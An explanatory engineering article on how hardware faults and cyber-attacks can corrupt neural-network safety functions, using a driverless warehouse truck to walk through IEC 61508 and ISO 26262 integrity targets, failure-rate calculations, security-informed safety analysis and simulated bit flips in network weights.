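# Hardware Faults and Cyber-Attacks on AI Safety Functions in Service

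## What a safety function is and how faults and attacks can defeat it

A safety function is an action that a machine must perform to reach or keep a safe state. For example, a press stops when a hand crosses a light beam, and a valve opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. For decades engineers built these functions from switches, relays and short programs, and could specify in advance how each should respond to its inputs. Some newer machines use a neural network for part of the function, usually to recognise something in a camera image. Assessors examine the network before the machine goes into service, but it then runs for years on electronics that age, pick up interference and are sometimes attacked. Any of these can change what the network computes without any change to its design.

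Suppose a driverless truck carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. Its safety function is to stop before it touches anyone. An onboard neural network processes each image from a forward-facing camera, and when it detects a person in the truck's path, the computer sends a command to the brake. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) lists driverless industrial trucks among the applications that could use AI-based safety systems.

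### Safety integrity and its levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022), represents a safety function as a loop that runs from a sensor through a "logic solver" to a "final element". On the truck, these are the camera, computer and brake. A hazard analysis determines what the loop has to do, and a risk assessment determines how dependably it has to do it. This dependability is called safety integrity. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, quotes the standard's definition of it as the probability that the system performs the safety function satisfactorily under all the stated conditions and within a stated time.

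The standard grades this probability in four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the most demanding. The next section covers the numerical target for each level. A SIL applies to a safety function, not a component, so a supplier who advertises a "SIL 2 chip" can only mean that the chip could support a SIL 2 function. For the truck, the level applies to the whole loop, so a flawless network is not enough if the lens is dirty.

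ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to cars, lorries and motorcycles. It uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from ASIL A, the least stringent, to ASIL D. The level determines which requirements and safety measures a manufacturer must apply. ISO 26262 does not cover warehouse trucks, but much of the research on AI hardware faults comes from the car industry and uses its terms.

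A safety function can let people down in two ways, and Fowler keeps them apart. It can fail to act, so that the truck drives on towards a person. It can also act wrongly, so that the truck brakes hard for nobody and sheds its load. Failing to act only gives back some of the protection that the function was there to provide, whereas a false stop creates a danger that did not exist before. Fowler puts this as a subtraction:

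actual risk reduction = maximum risk reduction − risk from corrupt operation − risk from loss of the function

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never broke down. It is still less than perfect, because even a system that is working properly cannot handle some situations.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers divide what everyday speech calls a fault into faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the moment when the system's behaviour departs from correct service. If a particle from a cosmic-ray shower strikes the truck's memory, the strike is the fault, the altered number in memory is the error, and the missed stop is the failure.

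Many errors never cause a failure. The program may overwrite the altered number before using it, or the number may not affect the result for that image. A fault can also lie dormant for months until some input exercises the defective part. The chain of fault, error and failure repeats from one component to the next, since a camera failure is an external fault for the computer that receives its images.

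Attacks fit the same scheme. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault. Like most external faults, it can do harm only if the system already has a weakness, called a vulnerability. They compare an intrusion to a burst of radiation that gets through poor shielding. In one of their examples, a person heats a memory chip with a hairdryer until it makes errors that let software break the security rules. The heat causes these errors in the same way as it would in a computer that overheated by accident, but here someone intends them.

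### One camera frame, from lens to brake

The image sensor turns light into numbers, and a cable carries them to the computer. A physical fault here might be a noisy connection. *AFarePart* (2025), a paper on making networks tolerate hardware faults, lists noisy links, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference as causes of flipped bits in a network's inputs and intermediate values. An attacker could shine a laser into the lens, or put up a printed pattern designed to stop the network from detecting a person standing next to the pattern.

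The frame then waits in memory, which also holds the network's weights. These are the numbers, often millions of them, that are set in training and determine what the network computes. Radiation can flip a bit in a weight. So can Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in the neighbouring rows. The damage looks the same, but radiation strikes at random while an attacker can target particular weights, so *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies random faults separately. The next frame replaces a damaged one within a fraction of a second, but a damaged weight is used to process every later frame until something reloads it.

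Next, an accelerator, a chip that performs thousands of multiplications in parallel, combines the frame with the weights. A worn transistor may leave one of its signals stuck at 0 or 1. The effect of a fault depends on where it occurs. Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, explains that a flipped bit in one register of a graphics processor (GPU) will probably corrupt a single point in an intermediate image, whereas a flipped bit in the scheduler, the circuit that assigns work, can disrupt thousands of parallel operations. Attackers can cause such errors by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage, a technique called voltage glitching. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) lists it with electromagnetic pulses, lasers and Rowhammer as ways to corrupt a network while it runs.

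The neural network outputs a list of possible objects, each with a score. Ordinary software compares the scores with a threshold and, if a person's score is high enough, sends a message to the brake controller over the truck's internal network. A loose connector can garble or drop that message. An attacker with access to the wiring can forge another message that cancels it, or flood the internal network so that the message arrives late. Avižienis and colleagues treat wrong timing as a kind of failure, which it clearly is for a brake. Any of these problems can cause the truck to hit someone even if the neural network worked correctly.

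### How long faults last and where failures come from

Hardware engineers sort faults by duration. A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, happens once and leaves the circuit undamaged. A permanent fault, such as a stuck transistor, stays until someone replaces the part. An intermittent fault comes and goes at the same spot, typically appearing when the chip is hot, its voltage is low, or the data take a certain form.

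Sources use "transient" and "intermittent" differently. Meta (2025) classifies load-dependent faults and crashes from overheating in its data centres as "transient", although many engineers would call them intermittent. Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" for both transient physical faults and hard-to-reproduce design faults. A fault's effect can also outlast the fault itself. A particle strike on a stored weight is over in far less than a second, but the weight remains wrong afterwards.

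Safety standards also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random failures come from physical degradation or disturbance. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but across many devices they occur at some rate. Systematic failures have a definite cause, such as a wrong specification, a software bug or a botched repair, and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC also classes electromagnetic interference as a cause of systematic failures. For example, a badly shielded cable will misbehave every time the same motor starts up beside it. An attack is much like a systematic failure, since a trick that works on one truck should work on every truck with the same weakness, but a person chooses when it happens, so no failure rate describes its timing.

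IEC's overview cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery. In 65 per cent of them, the primary cause existed before the system entered service, mostly in the specification. Changes made after commissioning accounted for 20 per cent, and operation and maintenance for 15 per cent. The sample is small and the study was not about AI, but it suggests that most failures in service have causes other than worn parts.

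### Four outcomes of a hardware fault

A fault has four possible results, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that works on data-centre hardware.

- The fault has no effect on the output, and engineers call it benign or masked.
- The hardware detects the error and repairs it.
- The hardware detects the error but cannot repair it.
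- The output is wrong and nothing reports it, which is silent data corruption.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data. In the usual design, as the AI company Adept describes it, these bits allow the memory to repair one flipped bit and to detect two, so the same kind of fault can either be corrected or stop the program with a fault signal. Adept was investigating corrupted results in a program that had not stopped, and the counters that record memory errors showed nothing unusual. It concluded that the hardware had made a mistake in a calculation. Error-correcting memory does not catch such mistakes, because it only checks whether data has changed since it was stored, not whether it was correct to begin with.

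Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU with permanent faults in its logic. Excluding faults that had no effect, they counted about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the chip either raised an alarm or hung. These proportions may not hold for the smaller chip in a truck, or for transient faults. A computer that hangs sends no brake command, and only a separate timer can detect the hang.

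### Why silent corruption is hard to notice

A conventional safety program often has a known right answer. If the pressure is above the limit, the valve must open, and a second program can check that it did. There is no such rule for checking whether a neural network has correctly detected a person in a new camera image. Networks are used for this task because no formula specifies which pixels make up a person. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists this absence of a prior specification among the basic problems of verifying AI.

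Suppose the truck brakes for any person who scores above 0.5. An intact network gives a woman behind a pallet 0.8, and a corrupted one gives her 0.4. The lower score doesn't look like a fault, because an intact network often gives similar scores to shadows and coat stands. Rech asks how anyone can confirm a result that is probabilistic even without faults. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that most networks give the same output each time for the same input. The uncertainty is about whether that output matches the world. Running each frame twice on separate hardware would therefore expose many hardware errors, but it would roughly double the computing required.

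Checks that need less computation look for impossible values, such as infinity or the "not a number" code that follows an invalid calculation. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, these made up only 1.01 per cent of some 600 million corrupted values. About half of the corrupted values were zeros, and the rest were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. Zero is common inside a neural network, so these checks don't flag it either. Meta reports the same difficulty in practice, where anomaly detectors catch large deviations in a model's output but small ones take extensive debugging to find.

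Some silent corruption does no harm. Rech calls an error tolerable if the network still detects objects well enough, such as when a person's outline shifts by a few millimetres, and critical if the network misses a person or detects something that isn't there. Nobody in the warehouse can tell the two kinds apart as they happen, because neither leaves a trace. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, raises the problem of estimating how often silent errors occur.

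### A corrupted network and a badly trained one

An intact network also makes mistakes. If the training images contained few people crouching, the truck may fail to detect a crouching worker even if every bit in its memory is correct. In Fowler's subtraction, such mistakes lower the maximum risk reduction, whereas a hardware fault increases the amounts subtracted from it. The car industry covers the two in separate standards, ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers both and lists insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components as separate sources of risk.

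In principle, investigators can test for corruption inside the truck by loading the approved weights onto healthy hardware and running the recorded frame again. If the network still misses the worker, the weakness lies in its training. If it now detects her, something in the truck had corrupted the weights or the calculation. The test can't detect damage that occurred before the recording, such as interference on the camera cable. The printed pattern would fool the healthy copy too, so the test would reveal the vulnerability left by training but not that an attacker had exploited it without altering anything inside the truck.

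In practice, different teams often handle the two problems. The British standards body BSI published a worked safety case for a network that detects traffic signs, which assumes that someone else has dealt with hardware failures. This division of work is reasonable if another team has actually done so. A new ISO/IEC series, TS 22440, will cover AI used inside a safety function and, according to BSI, will include general guidance on how security threats affect safety. Its third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record.

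### Time to react, and whether stopping helps

How much a fault matters depends on how long it can go unnoticed. ISO 26262 defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The chip maker Texas Instruments explains that this interval must cover the time a safety mechanism needs to detect the fault and the time the system then needs to reach a safe state.

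Suppose the truck is moving at 2 metres per second when a fault stops it from detecting a person standing 5 metres ahead. Without intervention, it reaches her in 2.5 seconds. If the truck needs 2 metres to stop, it has to start braking within 1.5 seconds, which is 30 frames at 20 frames per second. A transient fault that spoils one frame delays braking by 0.05 seconds, or 10 centimetres of travel. A flipped bit in a weight could spoil all 30. The calculation is easy once someone has chosen the distance, but that choice takes judgement, because a person might also step out at 3 metres. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) finds that car makers can identify when a fault begins but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

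Standing still is nearly always safe for the truck, so it can stop whenever its checks detect a fault, even one they cannot repair, and the result is a late delivery. The main danger is therefore silent corruption, which the checks don't detect. Stopping this way also makes it easy for an attacker who only wants to halt the warehouse, since triggering any of the checks is enough.

A car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot simply stop, and neither can an aircraft in flight, so they need control systems that keep working after a fault. Engineers call such systems fail-operational, and they require another channel that can take over in time. In these vehicles, even a detected error is dangerous if it cannot be corrected, because detection alone does not keep the vehicle under control.

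## How failure rates become a safety claim, and why attacks have no rate

To check hardware against a demanding safety integrity level, engineers estimate how often each part fails, exclude the failures that are harmless or that built-in checks catch, and compare the remaining rate with the target. They cannot confirm the level by watching one truck, because the target may allow only one dangerous failure in ten million hours, and a truck that works day and night for ten years runs for fewer than 90,000 hours.

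### Hourly targets

IEC 61508 sets two kinds of target, depending on how often a function has to act. If it has to act no more than once a year, like many emergency valves, the target is a probability of failing when needed. The truck may have to stop for people several times an hour, so its target is an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. These frequencies are so low that engineers count them in FIT ("failures in time"), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

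The equivalent in ISO 26262 is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures, or PMHF. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) describes it as the average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, lists the target values, which ISO 26262 requires for ASIL C and D, recommends for ASIL B and omits for ASIL A. The standard also sets targets for two ratios, explained below. Saxena (2021) gives these targets alongside the hourly figures in *Diverse Redundancy & Testability*, a talk from the chip maker NVIDIA.

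| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 | not used | not used |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 | not used | not used |
| ASIL B | below 10⁻⁷ | below 100 | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ | below 10 | at least 99% | at least 90% |

Suppose a company runs 10,000 trucks for 5,000 hours a year each, or 50 million hours in total. At 100 FIT it should expect five dangerous failures a year, and at 10 FIT one every two years. Saxena compares the ASIL D figure with fatal crashes on American roads, which he puts at 283 to 566 FIT for 2015, and concludes that ASIL D is about 50 times better. The comparison is loose because the crash figure covers fatal crashes from any cause, whereas the 10 FIT covers only random hardware failures that violate a safety goal,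 not all of which would be fatal.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft for the third edition of IEC 61508, sets 1 FIT as the lowest target for any single system, on the grounds that complex electronics cannot currently do better. According to the draft, nobody can generally quantify the probability of systematic failures, but a manufacturer may still claim the hourly target for the whole safety function if it has met all the standard's other requirements, such as those on specification, testing and maintenance. A SIL 3 claim therefore rests on a calculation about hardware and a judgement that good engineering practice has kept systematic failures rare enough.

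### Diagnostic coverage and the two hardware metrics

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that built-in checks detect:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

ISO 26262 divides faults more finely. A single-point fault can defeat the safety goal by itself, in a part that no safety mechanism protects. A residual fault can also do so by itself, in a part that has a mechanism, because the mechanism misses it. A multiple-point fault does harm only in combination with another, independent fault, and it is latent if neither a mechanism nor the driver notices it. Writing λ for the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, and adding a label for each kind of fault, the two metrics are:

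single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ single-point + λ residual) ÷ λ

latent-fault metric = 1 − λ latent ÷ (λ − λ single-point − λ residual)

*ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out that the single-point fault metric closely resembles the "safe failure fraction" in IEC 61508, except that it also counts multiple-point faults as safe. Counting them as safe is generous, which probably explains the need for the latent-fault metric. For example, if the circuit that corrects flipped bits in memory breaks without being detected, the failure has no effect until the next bit flips.

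Both metrics are ratios, so unreliable hardware with excellent checks can score well and still fail too often. The chip maker Infineon explains that ISO 26262 therefore also requires an evaluation of the remaining risk. A manufacturer can use the PMHF or an alternative method for this.

### A worked example

The rates in this example are illustrative. The truck's network has 100 million weights of 8 bits each, which fill 800 megabits (Mbit) of memory. Bits flip at a rate of 100 FIT per megabit. One per cent of flips would make the truck fail to detect a person, and error-correcting code (ECC) in the memory corrects or detects 99.9 per cent of those. The accelerator's logic adds 50 FIT of dangerous faults, and its checks detect 90 per cent of them.

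| Step | Weight memory | Accelerator logic |
|---|---|---|
| All bit flips | 800 × 100 = 80,000 FIT | – |
| Dangerous faults | 1% of 80,000 = 800 FIT | 50 FIT |
| Coverage of the checks | 99.9% | 90% |
| Undetected dangerous faults | 0.8 FIT | 5 FIT |

The total is 5.8 FIT. Memory with a bit flip every 12,500 hours, or about 17 months of continuous running, contributes far less to it than logic that seldom fails. The size of the gap is plausible, since Saxena gives raw rates in the tens of thousands of FIT for transient faults and in the hundreds for permanent ones. Improving the ECC to 99.99 per cent would cut the total by 0.72 FIT, whereas raising the logic's coverage to 99 per cent would cut it by 4.5.

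A rate of 5.8 FIT would be within the 10 FIT limit for ASIL D if the truck were a road vehicle, but the camera, the cable and the brake controller have to share that limit. If the engineer pools memory and logic, the single-point fault metric is 1 − 5.8 ÷ 80,050, or 99.99 per cent. For the logic alone it is 90 per cent, which is only good enough for ASIL B. Pooling hides this weakness because the memory has a huge number of well-controlled flips. Saxena lists separate targets for permanent and transient faults, and an engineer who keeps them apart will notice the problem if the logic faults are mostly permanent. Counting another 50 FIT of harmless logic faults in the denominator would raise the logic figure only to 95 per cent.

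Latent faults add to the total over time. Suppose the ECC circuit fails at a rate of 10 FIT and no test checks it. The chance that it has failed rises to 0.05 per cent over 50,000 hours, averaging half that over the period. While the circuit is broken, the memory's 800 FIT of dangerous flips go uncorrected, which adds 0.2 FIT on average. A test at each start-up would remove nearly all of this.

### What the calculation assumes

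The 1 per cent is the least certain number in the example. It depends on the network, how the chip stores the weights and how close a typical person's score is to the braking threshold. Researchers estimate it by flipping bits in simulation, which the next section covers. If the true share were 10 per cent, the memory would contribute 8 FIT and the total would be 13, too high for ASIL D. Retraining the network could change the share even if the hardware stayed the same, and the old calculation would then no longer apply.

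Failure rates can be added whether or not the faults are independent, but any credit for redundancy depends on an assumption about independence. Suppose the truck has two accelerators, each with 5 FIT of undetected dangerous faults, and either can stop the truck alone. If the faults are independent and a thorough test every 10,000 hours finds them, the chance that both chips fail between tests is 2.5 in a billion, equivalent to 0.00025 FIT. Now suppose that 2 per cent of failures have a cause that affects both chips, such as a surge in a shared power supply. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and the 2 per cent is the "beta factor". They contribute 0.1 FIT, 400 times as much as the independent failures. IEC's 2026 text for the hardware part of the third edition adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions.

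Two identical accelerators also load the same weights. If a faulty update corrupts the file before either chip reads it, both will produce the same wrong answer. Saxena recommends "design diversity", meaning two channels of different design, as a defence against shared design errors. He also shows how much a backup depends on fault detection. He adds a standby to a system with 200 FIT, and the standby takes over when checks detect a fault. If the checks detect 99 per cent of faults, the pair has about 2 FIT. If they detect 90 per cent, it has about 20, because the standby never takes over after an undetected fault.

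Coverage is an average over a particular mix of faults. ECC works well against radiation because most strikes flip only one bit in a word, the block of data that the code protects. If three bits in a word flip, the usual code may miss the error or "correct" the wrong bit. The 99.9 per cent therefore depends as much on the natural mix of flips as on the memory. Permanent faults have a different mix, and Saxena warns that ECC and similar checks do not detect them all. He proposes testing the chip whenever the driver switches the car on or off, with periodic tests on the road that finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

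### What an attacker changes

In the example, a random flip in the weight memory has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous and a 0.1 per cent chance of then escaping the ECC, so one flip in 100,000 does both. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip is much more likely to succeed. With a copy of the network, they can work out in advance which weights matter for detecting people. With enough control over the memory, they can flip several bits in one word in a pattern that the ECC misses. Researchers have done this on real memory, in attacks described in a later section.

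A random fault that blinds the truck at night in an empty aisle may come to light before anyone gets hurt, but an attacker can wait until someone is in the way. The attacker can also arrange combinations of failures that would almost never happen by chance, such as disabling a monitor and then corrupting the network it watches. Menon and Vidalis note that a security breach may defeat the separation between safety-critical code and the rest, which removes the independence that a redundancy calculation relies on. And since the same attack should work on every truck, it could disable a whole fleet in one afternoon.

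Attackers can make a sound safety function inadequate without touching it. In *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin imagines a chemical reactor that engineers expect to overheat once a year. If an intruder makes it overheat every day, the strain on its materials may invalidate the safety analysis. In the warehouse, an attacker could similarly alter the route planner so that trucks keep driving past the canteen at lunchtime. The person detector would work as well as before, but it would have many more chances to fail.

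### What IEC 61508 requires about attacks

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions attacks in clauses that Ladkin reproduces. The hazard analysis must cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If it identifies a foreseeable security threat, a security threats analysis "should" follow, and then a vulnerability analysis to specify security requirements. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The hardware part has no clause on security, and the software part only requires the safety manual to describe any security measures taken. Ladkin concludes that the standard requires no specific action to improve security. He contrasts it with IEC 61511, the version for process plants, which requires a security risk assessment and a design that withstands the risks found.

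The third edition divides the work in the same way. IEC's 2026 text, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, limits its own requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to the IEC 62443 series for industrial security. The 2025 draft added that protective measures are "essential" throughout the life of the system where an assessment has found a foreseeable cyber risk. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

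So an assessor has to consider whether someone might attack the truck, but IEC 61508 gives no way to include that possibility in the 5.8 FIT figure. Engineers disagree about what to do next.

### Keeping the analyses separate but coordinated

One school wants safety and security specialists to do their own analyses and exchange results at agreed points. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), better known as TR 63069, is a technical report that gives guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together in this way. In the car industry, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) notes that ISO 21434 requires a cybersecurity argument, while manufacturers have long used safety cases to show compliance with ISO 26262. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably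 safe for a stated use.

There are good practical reasons to keep safety and security analyses separate. Failure rates for memory change slowly, but someone may publish a new attack tomorrow. The code of practice from the IET, a British engineering institution, lists the contrast between dynamic cyber security and static safety analysis among the difficulties of combining the two. Keeping them separate lets the security team patch the fleet's network equipment every week without reopening the safety assessment. Secrecy is another reason. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) observes that safety information usually circulates widely, while organisations treat threat analyses as sensitive.

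A blog from Imperial College London reports the view that designers can use insecure components safely if they limit what those components can affect. On the truck, a simple speed limiter outside the network's control would reduce the harm from any corruption of the weights, whether a fault or an attack caused it.

Each team's assumptions about the other are the weak point. The OPC Foundation, which publishes industrial communication standards, has a safety protocol that covers only functional safety. It states that the final application needs a suitable security environment, and its compliance tests exclude security. This clearly leaves security to others, but someone has to take responsibility for it. *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification on security threats to safety-related control systems, covers deliberate malicious actions but excludes deliberate hardware manipulation such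 as rewiring or swapping components. Both teams could therefore do careful analyses and still miss an attacker who replaces the truck's memory module.

### Merging them

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue in *Security-Informed Safety* that an insecure system is not safe, so the safety case itself has to deal with attacks. They think the hazards stay the same, but judgements about how likely those hazards are to lead to an accident may change. They go claim by claim through an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, asking what security would change.

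Much of the case changes. The original claims that the device will cope with future events, such as component failures. The revised case must also cover malicious events and the gradual weakening of the defences as attackers become more capable, which may shorten the time that equipment can stay in service. Another claim is that the delivered device is equivalent to the one the assessors examined. For the truck, this would include evidence that nobody altered the weights during delivery. Bloomfield and colleagues also add a claim about confidentiality, since leaked design details, which for the truck would include a copy of its weights, can make an attack easier.

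Their risk assessment has eight steps. The analysts define the system and collect any existing safety case, identify threats, and adjust their models of the system to suit. In a preliminary analysis, they look for serious consequences and vulnerabilities. They then work out specific attacks, match them to likely attackers, review the defences and report the results. They build the safety case in parallel.

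Netkachova and Bloomfield's 2016 article, also called *Security-Informed Safety*, adds a commercial argument that customers do not want to pay twice for assurance, or to discover late in a project that a security measure conflicts with a safety one. The truck's automatic stop creates one such conflict, since an attacker can use it to halt work in the warehouse. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* describes how falsified data could steer a vehicle that uses machine learning into an obstacle that its sensors had detected, or trigger its emergency brake in the middle of a junction. A safety team would regard that braking as a protective response unless its analysis included an attacker who wanted to cause it.

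Merging does not improve the evidence, though. British safety cases usually have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that showing this for security risks "will be problematical". A merged case also needs reviewing whenever the threat changes, the burden that advocates of separation want to avoid.

### Intrusion-mode analysis

One option for a merged analysis is to adapt failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which safety engineers already use. They list the ways each component can fail and the effect of each failure, then score each failure for its severity, its probability and how easy it is to detect. They use the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

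*Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection* (2023) explains the security version, IMECA, in which intrusions take the place of failures. Each row contains a threat, a vulnerability, an attack and its effects. The analyst then calculates:

criticality = probability × severity × recovery

The recovery score is lower when the system is quicker and cheaper to restore. The paper's own extension, SISMECA, splits the effects column into security effects and safety effects, so that the analyst can pick out attacks that could hurt someone. A row for the truck might describe a malicious maintenance laptop that exploits unsigned weight files to replace the weights. The security effect would be a loss of integrity, and the safety effect would be a missed person.

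The paper applies the method to attacks on the shore control centre of an autonomous ship. One attack is rated medium probability and high severity before any measures are applied. Security measures reduce the probability to low, and safety measures reduce the severity to medium. Either set of measures alone leaves a medium risk, but both together reduce it to low. Separate safety and security teams could each have reported a medium risk without seeing that their combined measures would make it low.

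Analysts assign these probabilities as grades of low, medium or high. The grades are useful for ranking, but analysts cannot convert "low" into FIT, and an analyst who has never heard of an attack will not give it a row.

### Estimating how likely an attack is

The boldest proposal is to estimate the likelihood of attack and include it in the safety calculation. The best argument for it is that leaving the likelihood out amounts to setting it at zero. A company with a fixed budget has to choose between better checks on the accelerator and better locks on the maintenance port, and it cannot compare them without estimating how much risk each removes. Analysts can make this easier by separately estimating how often someone attempts an attack and how often an attempt succeeds, and engineers can test the second.

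Netkachova and Bloomfield do something like this for power grids and other infrastructure. They model each component as a machine that moves between states over time, add an explicit model of the attacker, and run the simulation many times to see how many components fail and for how long. They acknowledge that the analyst has to justify the assumptions about the attacker's capability and how often attacks occur, and that the result is only as good as that justification.

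Ladkin thinks probability is the wrong concept here. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, he follows a vulnerability through five levels:

1. Nobody knows that it exists.
2. Someone knows, but not which internal state of the system triggers it.
3. They know the state, but not how to bring it about.
4. A working exploit exists.
5. Someone has installed the exploit in the system.

Up to the third level, harm occurs only as often as the system enters the bad state by itself, and engineers can reasonably study that frequency. From the fourth level onwards, harm depends on whether someone with the skill and access wants to cause damage. Ladkin asks what probability an engineer could give to an intruder having just quarrelled with a lover. The danger can rise enormously overnight without any change to the machine.

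This is a strong argument against treating attacks as having a stable failure rate. It is weaker against probability as a degree of belief, which insurers and intelligence analysts routinely apply to human decisions. But a degree of belief would have to be very precise to support a safety integrity claim. Random faults already account for 5.8 FIT of the 10 FIT limit, which leaves 4.2 FIT for attacks. For the company with 10,000 trucks, that is one successful attack on one truck about every five years. A single attack that disabled the whole fleet would use up the allowance for more than 47,000 years, and no record of past attacks could show that such an event is that rare. Estimates of attack likelihood can therefore help a company decide where to spend its money, but they cannot show that the truck meets its hourly target.

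Ladkin instead proposes recording what is possible. For each vulnerability, the analyst notes the level it has reached, the severity of the hazard, whether an attacker would have to modify the system, and whether a person would have to trigger the attack. The assessment changes when someone finds an exploit or a way to install it, and a security team can watch for both. This assessment cannot be added to the hardware failure rate of 5.8 FIT, so anyone who uses both in a safety case has to state that the rate assumes nobody has tampered with the truck, and justify that assumption separately.

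## What simulated faults do to neural networks

The failure-rate calculation for the warehouse truck assumed that 1 per cent of bit flips in its weight memory would stop it from detecting a person. Researchers can't work out such a figure from a network's design alone, so they estimate it by fault injection. They run the fault-free network on an input, run it again on the same input with a bit flipped or a wire stuck, and compare the outputs. They repeat this many thousands of times and calculate the share of faults that changed the output. That share depends heavily on where they put the faults and which changes they count as harmful.

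### Three levels of simulation

The quickest way to simulate a fault is to alter numbers in the network's software. A program picks a weight or an intermediate value, flips one of its bits and lets the calculation continue. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) describes this as faster than lower-level injection and independent of any particular chip, but less accurate. The method closely reproduces a particle strike on a stored weight, because the strike also changes a stored bit. It reproduces faults in the accelerator poorly, because the accelerator contains registers (small stores that hold a value between steps of a calculation) and control signals that have no counterpart in the software.

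To include those parts, researchers simulate the processor's design at "register-transfer level", which describes every register and how values move between registers at each tick of the clock. This takes much longer. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) timed the first layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on an accelerator with an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers. One pass took 1 hour 16 minutes when they simulated the whole chip and under six seconds when they simulated only the grid. Their tool simulates the grid only for the small block of the calculation that contains the fault and runs the rest in ordinary software. It is on average 6 per cent slower than software-only injection.

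The most detailed simulations represent the logic gates that make up the registers and multipliers. At this level a researcher can hold a single wire at 0 or slow down a single transistor. Because gate-level tests take so long, *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a study of an accelerator for satellites, ran them on smaller network layers. It sampled 100,000 faults for each scenario.

Some researchers load the design into a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they can reconfigure, and inject faults there. *FPGA-Based Emulation and Fault Injection for CNN Inference Accelerators* (2025) reports running a network 4.9 times as fast this way as on a small ARM processor. Accuracy fell as the number of faulty multipliers rose, and some multipliers mattered more than others, with no clear pattern. However, *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns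 that fault rates from FPGAs do not translate directly to finished chips. Only tests on the finished chips, such as putting them in a particle beam, avoid that problem, but these tests reveal little about what happens inside them.

Nobody can simulate every possible fault at any of these levels. Tonetto and colleagues cite an estimate that doing so for ResNet-20, a small network that classifies tiny images, would take over 17 million simulations, or months of computing. The memory that stores the truck's network weights has 800 million bits, and flipping any one of them could affect each image differently.

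### Flipping one bit of a weight

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values it represents:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128, which makes the exponent 254 and the weight 2¹²⁷.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
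|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The last flip changes the weight by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, too little to show in any output. Flipping the second exponent bit effectively deletes the weight, but a network with millions of weights usually works without one of them. The top exponent bit is 0 in practically any weight between −1 and 1, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, and the result is far larger than everything added to it.

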